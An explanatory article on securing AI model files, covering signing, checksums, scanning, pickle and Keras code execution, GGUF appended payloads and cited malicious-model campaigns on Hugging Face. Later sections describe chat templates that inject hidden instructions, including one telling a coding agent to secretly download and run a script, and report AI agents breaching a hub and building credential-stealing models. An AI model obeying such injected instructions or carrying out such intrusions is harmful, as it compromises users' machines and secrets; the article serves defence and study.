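# Signing, Integrity Checking and Malware Scanning of AI Model Files

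## What a model consists of and what the three checks establish

A trained AI model is a set of files. The largest hold its weights, the numbers that training produced, and a program on the user's machine reads them to run the model. Anyone who has the files can copy them, change them and pass them on. Developers who release models openly usually do so through a model hub, a website that stores model files for anyone to download. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, put the number of models on Hugging Face, the best-known hub, at around 2.1 million in January 2026.

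Anyone who downloads one of these models runs files that a stranger made and other strangers may have handled. Three checks can reduce the risk. A checksum, a short value computed from a file, shows whether any byte has changed. A digital signature ties the files to a person or organisation that vouched for them. A scan searches the files for malicious content, such as code that would steal passwords. All three come from ordinary software distribution and are harder to apply to models, partly because the files are so large and partly because nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its numbers.

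### The files in one repository

A repository is the folder in which a publisher keeps one model on a hub. Imagine one with eight files, from a company that has trained a language model of 8 billion weights. At two bytes per weight the model takes up 16 gigabytes, which the company splits into four weight files of about 4 gigabytes each. It writes them in some model format, meaning a set of rules for writing a model to disk and reading it back. The other four files are tiny by comparison:

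- a configuration file, from which the loading program learns how many layers the model has and how to arrange the weights in them
- a tokenizer, the vocabulary and rules that cut text into the numbered pieces a model works on
- a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the single stretch of text the model reads
- a Python file with custom model code, which defines a type of layer that the standard libraries lack

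Siddiq and colleagues explain that the Python file is included because newer neural networks often contain a novel component, such as an unusual attention mechanism, that every user would otherwise have to rebuild by hand. Older networks used standard layers, which a configuration file could describe completely. Once the user allows it, the Python code runs on their machine with their full privileges.

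A model's small files also affect its behaviour. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a changed tokenizer can alter how a model splits up dangerous strings. A changed chat template alters what the model reads in every conversation. Checking only the four weight files therefore covers nearly all of the bytes but misses these changes. For this reason, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a single signed manifest, which lists all the model's files with the checksum of each.

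The example also includes a ninth file, which the company did not make. A hobbyist has downloaded the weights, quantized them (rewritten them with about four bits each instead of sixteen), and published the result under a separate account as a single file of about 4 to 5 gigabytes. The file is in GGUF, a format for running models locally that packs weights, settings and a chat template together. It fits on many laptops that would struggle with the original, so many people will run the hobbyist's file and never use the company's. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) starts from the observation that the typical user of local tools runs something other than the company's weights, even if the company has signed them carefully.

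### Who could alter the files on the way

An April 2025 post on Google's security blog describes three stages in making an AI application. One team trains a large model, another trains it further for a particular task, and a third builds it into a product. The teams often belong to different companies, with a hub between stages. The example model passes through fewer companies, but many people still handle it.

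During training, an employee or an intruder in the company's network could change the training data, the code or the finished weights. In October 2024, for example, the press reported that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with a training run. CoSAI adds that an insider can also tamper with a model between the end of training and publication, so it advises producers to sign as early as they can.

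Uploading needs only an access token, a string of characters that lets a program act for an account. In 2023 the security company Lasso Security found 1,681 valid Hugging Face and GitHub tokens that developers had left exposed, 655 of them with write permission, according to NHI Mgmt Group's *exposed hugging face tokens show how llm supply chains fail*. The tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. A thief with a write token can replace files under a name that people already trust, and Siddiq and colleagues expect users to be more willing to allow custom code when it comes from such a name.

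A hub's operator can change any file the hub stores, and so can an attacker who gains deep enough access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 break-in in which an autonomous AI agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's processing machines, harvested cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models. Its later account, which appears in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), narrowed the customer content that the agent had accessed to five datasets. Still, a new user who downloaded an unsigned model that week had to rely on the hub's assurance that the file was unaltered. A publisher's signature would have let the user check this without relying on the hub.

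The mirrors, proxies and caches used in downloading a model also hold copies of it. Siddiq and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker replaces the copy in a local cache. The repository on the hub stays clean, but the altered copy loads every time, with no further network traffic to reveal the change. The supply-chain threats listed in the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) include compromised mirrors, swapped artifacts and lookalike names.

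Conversion is the step at which the hobbyist made the GGUF file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) considers a dishonest redistributor who takes a GGUF file, replaces its chat template and uploads the result. This attacker needs an account on a hub and standard open-source tools, and does not change the weights. Even honest conversion is hard to verify, because it deliberately changes nearly every byte. The output depends on the original weights, the quantization recipe, the calibration text, the software version and even the hardware, so a second person who repeats the conversion on another platform can end up with different bytes. Repeating the conversion and comparing the files therefore cannot by itself settle whether the hobbyist was honest.

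Finally, a program on the user's machine reads the configuration, arranges the weights, runs the Python file if the user permits it, and applies the template. Someone with access to that machine could still change a file after the user checked it. CoSAI advises verifying files straight after download and, ideally, again immediately before loading.

All of this assumes that the publisher means well. In May 2026, a Hugging Face repository impersonated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the repository's Python loader fetched a program that stole data from Windows machines. The page showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated the figure. Nobody had tampered with the files, which reached users exactly as their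 publisher intended.

### The argument that models have a supply chain

Researchers studied poisoned training data for years before they paid much attention to model files. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the case for studying the files too. It treats a model as software. Training data corresponds to some of a program's third-party components, training code to source code, the training run to the build, and the finished model to the package that users install. The paper then takes a standard diagram of software supply chains, which marks eight points of attack between the developer's code and the user's machine, and looks for the equivalent attacks on models.

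Meiklejohn and colleagues find examples at several points: attacks on the widely used frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow, the ByteDance intern, the leaked tokens, accounts that pose as well-known organisations, and more than a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face. Because the security profession has never fully stopped malware or impersonation, they aim for detection. They follow a precedent from the web. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued website certificates, and engineers responded by building public logs of every certificate so that site owners could spot false ones. Meiklejohn and colleagues want publishers to sign their models and record each signing in a similar log.

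They also present the opposing view that open models have more urgent problems, that the tools are still changing too fast, and that any workable remedy would add too much overhead. In their measurements, hashing and signing the 30-gigabyte Llama-3.1-8B took about a second and a half on a large server, and the 2.3-terabyte Llama-3.1-405B took about 32 minutes. They respond to the concern about changing tools by arguing that hubs can adopt signing without any change to the underlying frameworks.

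The paper answers the objection about urgency less well. Many of its real incidents involve people who uploaded something hostile under their own account, while its remedy mainly guards against someone who alters an honest publisher's model. Its evidence for that kind of tampering is mostly of opportunity, such as write access in the wrong hands, so it makes a good case that attackers could tamper with models this way and a weaker one that they do. The argument has still been influential, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites it among the works that made researchers see model hubs as supply chains.

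### Same bytes, which publisher, hostile content

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and returns a fixed-length value, or checksum. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same checksum, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and a sound function makes it infeasible to construct another file with the same checksum. A user computes the checksum of the downloaded file and compares it with the one the publisher announced. If they match, the downloaded file has the same bytes as the publisher's.

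The comparison is only as reliable as the source of the announced value. Many people would take the value from the same hub page as the file, and anyone who can replace the file there can probably replace the value too.

A signature removes that dependence with a pair of keys. The private key is a long secret number that only the signer holds, and anyone may have a copy of the matching public key. The signer combines the private key with the hash of the data, or of the manifest, to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact data. The user still has to decide whose signature to accept, because a valid signature from an unknown account shows only that the account signed the data. CoSAI puts this decision before verification.

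A scanner reads the files, usually without running anything, and looks for content that its makers consider dangerous, such as instructions in a weight file that would start another program. It uses no keys or published values. If it flags nothing, the user knows only that this scanner did not detect anything dangerous. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security company JFrog found a new account publishing credential-stealing models on Hugging Face, and that one of them, which contained no weights, drew no warning from the hub.

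The people who could alter the example model leave different traces in the checksum and the signature:

| Who altered or made the files | Checksum, compared with the value on the hub | Publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder at the publisher, before signing | Matches | Valid |
| Thief of the publisher's hub account | Matches, because the hub lists the new files | Missing or invalid, unless the thief can also sign |
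| The hub, or an intruder there | Matches if the value changed along with the file | Missing or invalid |
| A mirror or cache | Differs | Invalid |
| The converter | Matches the converter's upload, not the original | None for the GGUF file |
| A publisher hostile from the start | Matches | Valid, in the hostile publisher's own name |

Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a hub could confirm publishers' identities for signing, so that a model is signed at upload with no extra work. That would greatly help adoption, but it might also let anyone who steals a publisher's hub login sign models as that publisher. The defence would then depend on the publisher watching the public log for signatures it never made.

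In the table's top and bottom rows, a hostile model passes both checks. Google's own claim for signing is conditional on the training infrastructure being trustworthy. Scanning might help in those two cases, but only if the scanner can recognise the hostile content. Scanners usually look for code that runs when the model loads. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) argues that they cannot recognise hostile behaviour trained into the weights, because it looks like any other ability until the triggering situation arises. Harmless files can also fail the checks. Correcting a typo in the configuration file changes its checksum, and a harmless model from a careful amateur may have no signature.

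The user with the laptop is in the weakest position, because the company's checksums and signature cover eight files that this user never downloaded. Unless the hobbyist has signed the GGUF file and the user has some reason to trust the hobbyist, the only check left is a malware scan.

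## How opening a model can run code or hide data

A scanner's checks should depend on the program that will open the model file. Some programs carry out instructions stored in a weight file. Others accept only labelled numbers, so the file ordinarily can't run code. Several popular formats fall between the two, with a file that describes the model's structure and a loading program that rebuilds Python objects from the description.

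### Pickle files are lists of instructions

Pickle is Python's format for saving objects, such as lists, tables or whole trained models, and the framework PyTorch uses it by default to save models. A pickle file contains the steps for rebuilding the object. A small interpreter in Python, the pickle machine, performs the steps in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile where it works mostly with the items on top.

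Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* shows the file produced by saving one sentence of text. Its five instructions set the format version, give the length of what follows, put the sentence on the stack, store it for later use, and stop. The program reading the file then returns the top item on the stack, which is the sentence.

To rebuild a tensor, Python has to call a function that builds tensors, so the pickle machine can also import and call functions. The harmless example below has the same six instructions as a file that the news site LWN analyzes, but it imports Python's built-in `len` function, which returns a length, and calls it on the word "tensor".

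| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports the length function by name | length function |
| MARK | Adds a marker | length function, marker |
| STRING | Adds the word "tensor" | length function, marker, "tensor" |
| TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into a set of arguments | length function, ("tensor") |
| REDUCE | Takes off the arguments and the function, calls the function, adds the result | 6 |
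| STOP | Hands back the top item | empty |

Opening this file returns the number 6. But the GLOBAL instruction contains only a module name and a function name, and the machine imports whatever they refer to. With a different function and argument, the same six instructions could delete documents or start a program before the user received anything to inspect.

A pickle file can carry an entire program as text and run it when loaded. According to Python's official manual page for *pickle*, the format stores a function's name and not its code, so a file can call only functions that already exist on the user's machine. But Hugging Face points out that these include built-in functions that run text as code, and a pickle file can import one of them and give it the program. The manual advises, "Only unpickle data you trust."

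Most pickle instructions are routine. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the sensitive ones into three kinds: import, invoke and alter. Import instructions fetch a function or object from outside the file. Invoke instructions call something. REDUCE is the plainest example. Others create an object from a class or restore an object's saved state through a method its class defines, and either can run code. Alter instructions change an existing object, for instance by adding an entry to a table.

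Altering is usually harmless, since a loader has to fill the model's own tables. It becomes dangerous when a file alters something outside the model. Python keeps a registry that lets a pickle file refer to a function by number. Qin and colleagues found that a file can change an entry in that registry and then ask for the number, so the dangerous function's name never appears in an import instruction, where a scanner would look for it. A loader can't simply refuse all three kinds of operation, because legitimate models need them. Pickle also remains common. Qin and colleagues found it in 9.3% of popular, recently created Hugging Face repositories.

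The pickle machine also runs each instruction as it reads it, without first checking that the file is complete. When the security company ReversingLabs tested a deliberately broken file, the dangerous calls ran before the machine reached the break. The machine ignores any bytes after the end of the pickled object, so an attacker can hide data there.

Since version 1.6.0, PyTorch has by default saved models as uncompressed ZIP files, according to its *Serialization semantics* (2026). Each ZIP file contains a pickle file named data.pkl, a folder of raw numbers with one file for each block, and small files that record the byte order and the version. The pickle file holds the structure, such as the tensors' names and shapes. It is also the part that can run code, and it usually makes up a tiny fraction of a 4-gigabyte weight file.

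A scanner could save a lot of time by reading only the pickle data, but it has to find that data first. Qin and colleagues divide loading into three stages: the framework locates the pickle data inside the package, the pickle machine interprets it, and the resulting objects form the model. PyTorch accepts more than one kind of package, and a scanner that unpacks a file differently from PyTorch may miss the instructions PyTorch will run. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default used a restricted loader that permits only listed functions.

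### Formats that rebuild a model from a description

Reading JSON, a common text notation for structured data, does not run any code, so several frameworks have moved from pickle to files built around JSON or similar notations. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined how much safety this brings. It compared the saving formats of five popular frameworks and the safeguards of five hubs, then searched for flaws in the formats advertised as both saving a complete model and loading it safely.

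Keras, a Python library for building neural networks, saves a model as a ZIP archive with a JSON file that lists the layers and their connections. One layer type, Lambda, can wrap any Python expression, which Keras stores as bytecode, the compiled form of Python code. Keras 2.13 added a safe_mode setting, on by default, to stop such layers from running an attacker's code when a model is loaded.

Google's TensorFlow framework has its own format, SavedModel, which stores a graph of operations for TensorFlow to execute. Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers abused these operations to reach files and the network while a model was running. TensorFlow's developers describe loading an untrusted SavedModel as insecure.

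ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, also stores a graph, but the graph can contain only operators from a fixed list unless the user adds libraries that supply more. This makes arbitrary code unlikely but also makes the format less flexible. Many models built with the scikit-learn library do not convert, and the format suits running a model much better than training it further. XGBoost, a library for models made of decision trees, can use JSON files that need no code because all its models share one structure, which the library already contains. Its documentation still recommends pickle to people who want to save the training settings along with the model.

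Two formats were presented as fully safe to load: Keras with safe_mode on, and Skops, a JSON-based format for scikit-learn that asks the user to approve any unfamiliar type of object before loading. Digregorio and colleagues reviewed the source code of both by hand and found six previously unknown flaws, three in each, that all let an attacker's file run arbitrary code.

In Keras, the JSON file names a class for each layer, but the loader would also accept the name of an ordinary Python function and call it. The developers responded in version 3.9 with an allowlist that confined imports mainly to Keras's own modules. The researchers bypassed it with functions from those modules, including one that switches safe_mode off during loading. They also found that Keras silently ignored safe_mode when the file was in HDF5, its older format. The three flaws in Skops were similar. In two, the loader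 could use a different function from the one whose name the user had approved. In the third, a feature for writing model descriptions fell back to a pickle-based loader, without warning, if the file was not a ZIP archive.

The developers fixed all six flaws, but Google's security team at first declined to treat the HDF5 problem as a vulnerability. The team told the researchers that it no longer considered safe_mode a reliable security boundary, and wrote, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code." The Keras developers then fixed the HDF5 problem in version 3.11.3. Fixes also reach users slowly. After the release of Keras 3.9, versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most of the newer ones.

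Digregorio and colleagues conclude that a file format cannot guarantee security, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. Keras and Skops both use JSON to name Python code that the loader must find and call, so they have much the same problem as pickle, though JSON is easier to read. The flaws in Keras and Skops have little bearing on formats that hold only numbers. More usefully, the paper observes that the risk grows with how much a format can express, whatever notation it uses.

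The paper also includes a survey on how people react to a reassuring name. The 53 of 62 respondents who had loaded or shared models rated their comfort with four short loading scripts from 1 to 10. Their average for Keras rose from 4.5 with safe_mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about arbitrary code fell from 44 to 8. For weights_only, the setting that controls PyTorch's restricted loader, the average rose from 5.9 to 7.0. Safe_mode reassured people more, although Google's own security team would not rely on it. The researchers recruited through social media and personal contacts, so the averages are only indicative.

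### The byte layouts of safetensors and GGUF

Hugging Face created safetensors so that people could share PyTorch weights without pickle. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes a safetensors file as having three parts. The first 8 bytes hold a number, N. The next N bytes are a JSON header, which lists each tensor's name, number type and shape, and where its data begins and ends. The rest of the file is the tensor data.

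A file might hold two tensors of 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. Tensor a has 2 rows and 3 columns, so it needs 12 bytes and runs from position 0 to 12. Tensor b has 4 entries, so it needs 8 bytes and runs from 12 to 20. Written compactly, the header takes 112 bytes. The whole file must be 8 + 112 + 20 = 140 bytes, which the loader can work out before it reads any weights. If the file has 141 bytes, the loader rejects it.

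The safetensors specification requires the tensors to cover the data completely, without holes. The stated purpose is to prevent polyglot files, which are valid in two formats at once, so that one program could read the file as a model and another as an archive or an executable. Other rules guard against files meant to exhaust the user's memory. The header cannot exceed 100 MB, and tensors cannot overlap, so the loaded tensors never take up more space than the file did.

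A publisher could hide something in a safetensors file, because the header has a free-text field for notes and the loader does not check the tensors' values. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, mentions *EvilModel* (2021), a paper on hiding malware in the low-order bits of a model's weights, where it barely changes the numbers. But the safetensors loader has no step to run the hidden bytes, so the attacker would need another program to extract them.

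GGUF is more complicated because a single file has to contain everything needed to run the model. The specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, lays it out in this order:

- 24 bytes that hold the letters "GGUF", the format version, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries
- the metadata entries, each with a name, a type and a value, which cover the model's architecture, its tokenizer and its chat template
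- a table that gives each tensor's name, dimensions, number type and starting position
- padding, in the form of zero bytes, up to the next multiple of 32 bytes or of another alignment that the metadata sets
- the tensor data, in which every tensor also starts on such a multiple

A program reading a GGUF file can calculate where the last tensor ends from its starting position, dimensions and number type. It doesn't have to check that the file ends there too, and the format has no field for the total length. Düzgün explains that programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio, which run GGUF models on personal computers, read only the byte ranges that the header points to. An attacker can therefore append an entire executable after the last tensor, and the model will load and answer as before, with no warning from the program.

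The formats probably differ because they were designed for different purposes. Hugging Face wanted safetensors to be a safe replacement for pickle. The GGUF specification lists its aims as single-file distribution, extensibility, fast loading, ease of use and completeness, but not resistance to hostile files. A GGUF reader could make a similar check with very little extra work, provided it allowed for the padding. Appended bytes are harmless until something extracts and runs them. In the malicious models that Düzgün found in November 2026, the chat template helped with that step.

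### Chat templates as programs

Most chat templates, which turn a conversation into the text that the model reads, use Jinja, a small language with variables, conditions and loops. A typical template loops through the messages, writes each one after a marker for its speaker, and ends with the marker that opens the model's reply. The program that runs the model applies the template before every reply.

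Because a template can test conditions, it can react to what the user wrote. For example, it might check the latest message for the word "recipe" and, if the word is there, add a sentence asking for metric units. The model would read this sentence with the rest of the conversation, but the user would not see it in the chat window. A hostile template adds a harmful instruction in the same way, and may do nothing unusual until its trigger word appears. Düzgün reports that *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, the study of dishonest GGUF redistributors, measured such attacks on 18 models and four inference engines.

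How much harm a malicious template can do depends on the software around the model. Düzgün notes that the C++ programs that run GGUF models process templates in a restricted engine without Python, so a template there cannot use the usual methods of reaching the operating system. It can still give instructions to a model that has command-line access, or make the model show the user a command to copy. Switching to safetensors does not remove the risk, because a safetensors model comes with a chat template too, stored outside the weight files, for example in tokenizer_config.json.

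### Custom model code and trust_remote_code

Python files in a model repository run when a program imports them. The transformers library, Hugging Face's toolkit for loading models, imports such files if the user sets an option named trust_remote_code to true. These include, for example, files whose names begin with "modeling_" or "configuration_". PyTorch Hub, which loads models from repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub, has a similar option named trust_repo.

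To find out how common such code is, Siddiq and colleagues started with a list of 15 model hubs and kept the five that were public, could be searched by a program, and allowed custom code to run during loading. They counted a repository if it had the custom_code tag or contained one of the Python files that loaders look for. They counted every repository on OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library.

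| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

The shares on the three large hubs are small, but they add up to about 46,000 repositories. On Hugging Face, new repositories with custom code rose from a few dozen a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025, the month Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen 3. Nearly two thirds of the custom models on Hugging Face generate text. The study counted repositories, not downloads, so it does not show how often people run this code.

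Siddiq and colleagues next found that 67,009 of 128,487 Python files could run when a model loads. They checked these files with three static analysers, which search source code for risky patterns without running it. Among the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, Bandit flagged 7.7%, CodeQL 5.2% and Semgrep 4.6%.

Many of the findings are minor. About 78% of Bandit's findings came from assert statements, which programmers use as debugging checks. More than 98% of CodeQL's came from a single rule about insecure comparison of secrets. Siddiq and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weak security habits, but the rule may well be raising false alarms. Language-model code has many variables named "token" that hold pieces of text, and in other software that name often refers to a password.

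Semgrep's results are more worrying. About 65% of the weaknesses it classified on Hugging Face involved unsafe loading of saved objects, mostly through pickle, and about 19% involved running text as code. A publisher can therefore offer weights in safetensors while the accompanying Python code still opens a pickle file. Bandit also reported 3,803 places where the code downloads from Hugging Face unsafely, so a user who reads every file in the repository may not see everything that will load.

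Siddiq and colleagues also searched for known malicious patterns with 7,657 rules for YARA, a tool that matches files against signatures. They saw no clear evidence of hidden malicious programs, and 83% of the matches on Hugging Face were for a 3D-graphics file format. The code they found was careless, but hostile code in the same position would do great damage. Hubs do little to contain either kind. As of October 2025, none of the five hubs ran custom code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, and only OpenMMLab had its maintainers review every contribution.

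Some developers misunderstand trust_remote_code, the setting that is supposed to protect them. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 relevant posts and code discussions from GitHub, Stack Overflow and Hugging Face. Some developers thought the setting only let the library read a model's descriptive data. Others confused it with choosing a fixed version of a model, and believed that doing one took care of the other. The two settings are separate, because trust_remote_code controls whether the repository's code may run, while the version setting controls which version of the repository is fetched. Some developers who understood the risk copied the repository and edited its files by hand, or modified the library itself, to avoid turning the option on. People mostly post when something has gone wrong, so the sample is better evidence of the kinds of mistake developers make than of how common each one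 is.

### Flaws in the programs that read data-only files

A format that holds only data still needs a program to read it, and that program may contain bugs. Programs that read GGUF files have had several related to integer overflow. A computer stores a whole number in a fixed number of bits, and a result that is too large wraps around to a small one. With 8 bits, for example, the largest number is 255, and 200 + 100 gives 44. If a program calculates a tensor's size this way, it may set aside 44 bytes of memory and then copy 300 bytes into it. The extra 256 bytes overwrite whatever is stored next to that memory, and an attacker can sometimes build a file that uses this to take control of the program.

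NVD's *CVE-2025-53630 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, describes such an overflow in the llama.cpp function that opens GGUF files. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) dates it to July 2025 and rates its severity 8.9 out of 10. The developers' fix missed some parts of the code. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* describes a second flaw in the same function that bypasses the fix and lets a file write at least 528 bytes past the end of the reserved memory. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the second flaw as published on 12 March 2026 with a severity of 7.8.

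A third flaw appeared twelve days later. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) reproduces its record, which describes how certain tensor dimensions made llama.cpp calculate a size of about 4 megabytes for a tensor that needed exabytes, or billions of gigabytes. The record lists running an attacker's code as a possible result. The developers have also fixed both 2026 flaws. In May 2026, a report on a security mailing list, Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026), listed further problems in llama.cpp's C++ reader and in the Python reader for the same format. For example, the C++ reader set no upper limit on the alignment value in the metadata, so a huge value could again cause an overflow.

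These flaws are still much less dangerous than pickle. An attacker has to find one, turn a memory error into control of the program, and reach someone who has not yet updated. With pickle, calling functions is the intended behaviour, and no update could remove it without breaking legitimate files. The size and design of the code that reads the file also matter. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the safetensors library has roughly 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for HDF5. The core of safetensors is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents most writes outside reserved memory.

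## Malicious models found on public hubs

Attackers have used several of these methods on Hugging Face, and so have researchers who wanted to show that the methods work. Since 2024, companies and academics have searched the hub for malicious models. They have found few relative to its size, but each search could detect only some kinds of attack.

### Pickle and Keras files

The software security company JFrog found roughly 100 models that secretly did something unwanted when a user loaded them, according to a March 2024 Ars Technica report reposted by l33tdawg (2024). Hugging Face had detected none of them. JFrog's researchers called 10 of the models "truly malicious". Most of the others seemed to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users.

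Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically in *Models Are Codes*. They wrote a detection program, MalHug, and ran it for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face that the Chinese financial company Ant Group keeps on its own servers. On 12 July 2024 the hub listed 760,999 models. The researchers could access 705,991 of them, but 133,058 of those repositories contained only a description and a settings file, which left about 573,000 to inspect.

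MalHug extracts the pickle data from a model file without loading it, translates the instructions into readable Python and picks out the dangerous operations. It does much the same with code in Keras Lambda layers. It then traces how data moves through the extracted code. Many harmless programs look up the user's login name or contact a server, but code that sends the login name to an unknown server is probably stealing information. MalHug also compares the code with patterns from known attacks, and experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand.

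The tracing is useful because harmless models often contain functions that look suspicious. In pickle files alone, MalHug counted 3,775 uses of `getattr`, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name. Hugging Face labels this function unsafe, but Zhao and colleagues found no malicious use of it.

The MalHug study found 91 malicious models, or about one in every 6,300 repositories that contained files. Of these, 76 used pickle or one of its variants and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. They had been uploaded between March 2022 and June 2024, so the oldest had been available for about two years. The study also found nine malicious scripts among 6,578 that load datasets, including one that stole passwords from the Chrome browser.

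Some of the 91 models were only demonstrations, but these were not always easy to tell from real attacks. One account had published ten models labelled "for research use", with a warning not to download them. But the models opened reverse shells, which let someone else run commands on the victim's computer, to addresses in Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. Zhao and colleagues treated them as a real attack.

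The same doubt applies to two models that ReversingLabs reported to Hugging Face on 20 January 2025. The hub's scanner had not flagged them as unsafe, and ReversingLabs named the evasion technique nullifAI. Hugging Face removed both models within a day, but they had already been online for more than eight months, judging by screenshots examined in Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025).

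Both models opened a reverse shell, but ReversingLabs thought they looked like tests of a new method. They didn't imitate any popular model, and their creator had compressed them in a way that PyTorch's standard loading function could not open. JFrog's researchers pointed out that demonstrations usually avoid harm, whereas a working reverse shell exposes the user to real interference. One of the two had a name similar to those of models JFrog had found earlier. Zhao and colleagues noticed the same resemblance in one of the models they found, so the same person or group may have made several of these models.

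Malicious pickle files were still appearing in 2026. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a model uploaded on 27 March that posed as one of Alibaba's. The person who found it reported it three days later, and it then disappeared from the hub. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes weight files that searched the user's machine for sensitive files and contacted outside servers. When Ali reported them on 5 May, Hugging Face had already flagged the model as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

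### The GGUF models of November 2026

Zhao and colleagues classed GGUF as safe from code injection, so MalHug did not cover it. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes a later search by the data-analysis company Splunk, which examined the chat templates in the 156,838 GGUF models that Hugging Face listed in January 2026. Splunk's program fetched only about the first 20 megabytes of each model, where the metadata is, to avoid downloading files of several gigabytes. After removing duplicates, Hodgkinson had roughly 50 distinct templates to read, and all were harmless. Hodgkinson called poisoned templates "a plausible but currently unexploited risk".

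On 26 November 2026 Düzgün, who writes for the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, of which 226,310 contained GGUF files. The scan analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by 27 November.

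In the larger campaign, an account called Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and were named after models that people expected other developers to release, presumably to attract searches. The other two contained models advertised as "uncensored", meaning they would not refuse requests. Both model files had a Windows program stored after the last tensor, in a part of the file that the software running the model does not read. One program was compressed, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus software checks for. The other was followed by half a megabyte of filler, so a scanner that read only the end of the file would find nothing unusual.

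At first, the chat templates in both models were clean. The models answered normally and the hidden program did nothing. On 26 November, the account replaced the templates with ones that included an instruction to begin every answer with a line of code. If the user copied and ran that line, it would unpack and start the hidden program. The account changed the templates again that day so that the line would work wherever the user had saved the model.

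The hidden program, which Düzgün calls ollie, gives an attacker remote control of the computer. It steals browser passwords, targets cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes and webcam images, and mines cryptocurrency when the machine is idle. According to ThreatRoundup, loading the model does not trigger any of this, because the user has to run the line of code.

The second account, timdedid, targeted people who use AI coding agents, which can run commands on the user's computer. When a user's message contained two common words that often begin questions, the template inserted a fake system instruction telling the agent to download a script and run it out of sight. The model file contained no hidden program. Düzgün could not recover what the script would have fetched next. The account had published the same file under three model names and put another copy on Ollama, a separate service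 for local models.

Reports differ on how the first campaign began and on the final number of downloads. 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article for the Hong Kong news site HK01, gives a total of 2,807 downloads by 29 November, when Hugging Face had removed all five models. That is compatible with Düzgün's figure from two days earlier. But the article also reports that the Mir2k files were completely clean at first, whereas Düzgün's analysis found that they contained the trojan before the template changed. Someone who downloaded one of these models on 24 November would therefore have the trojan on their disk, without the template that prompts them to start it.

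### A campaign by an AI agent

Two days before Düzgün's scan, JFrog found the account whose credential-stealing models included one without any weights. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of JFrog's analysis, the account first published a supposed tuned version of a small Llama model. The repository had three ways to run the same kind of theft: custom Python code, two pickle files, and a chat template that tried to break out of the program processing it. PyTorch's restricted loader blocks the pickle files by default, and the transformers library processes templates in a sandbox. The attack was therefore most likely to work against people who allowed custom code or whose software lacked those protections.

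The stealer collected passwords and access keys from the machine that loaded the model, then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. It first ran fourteen seconds after publication, evidently as a test, on the machine used to build it, and published the builder's own secrets. These included a key for OpenAI's services, a database password and a list of tasks. JFrog concluded from them with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model.

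The agent was running in ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing computer security by attacking it. A person sets the goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). JFrog could not identify who set this agent's goal. Help Net Security also quotes Microsoft's security researchers, who studied attacks with ARTEX and concluded that it introduces no new techniques.

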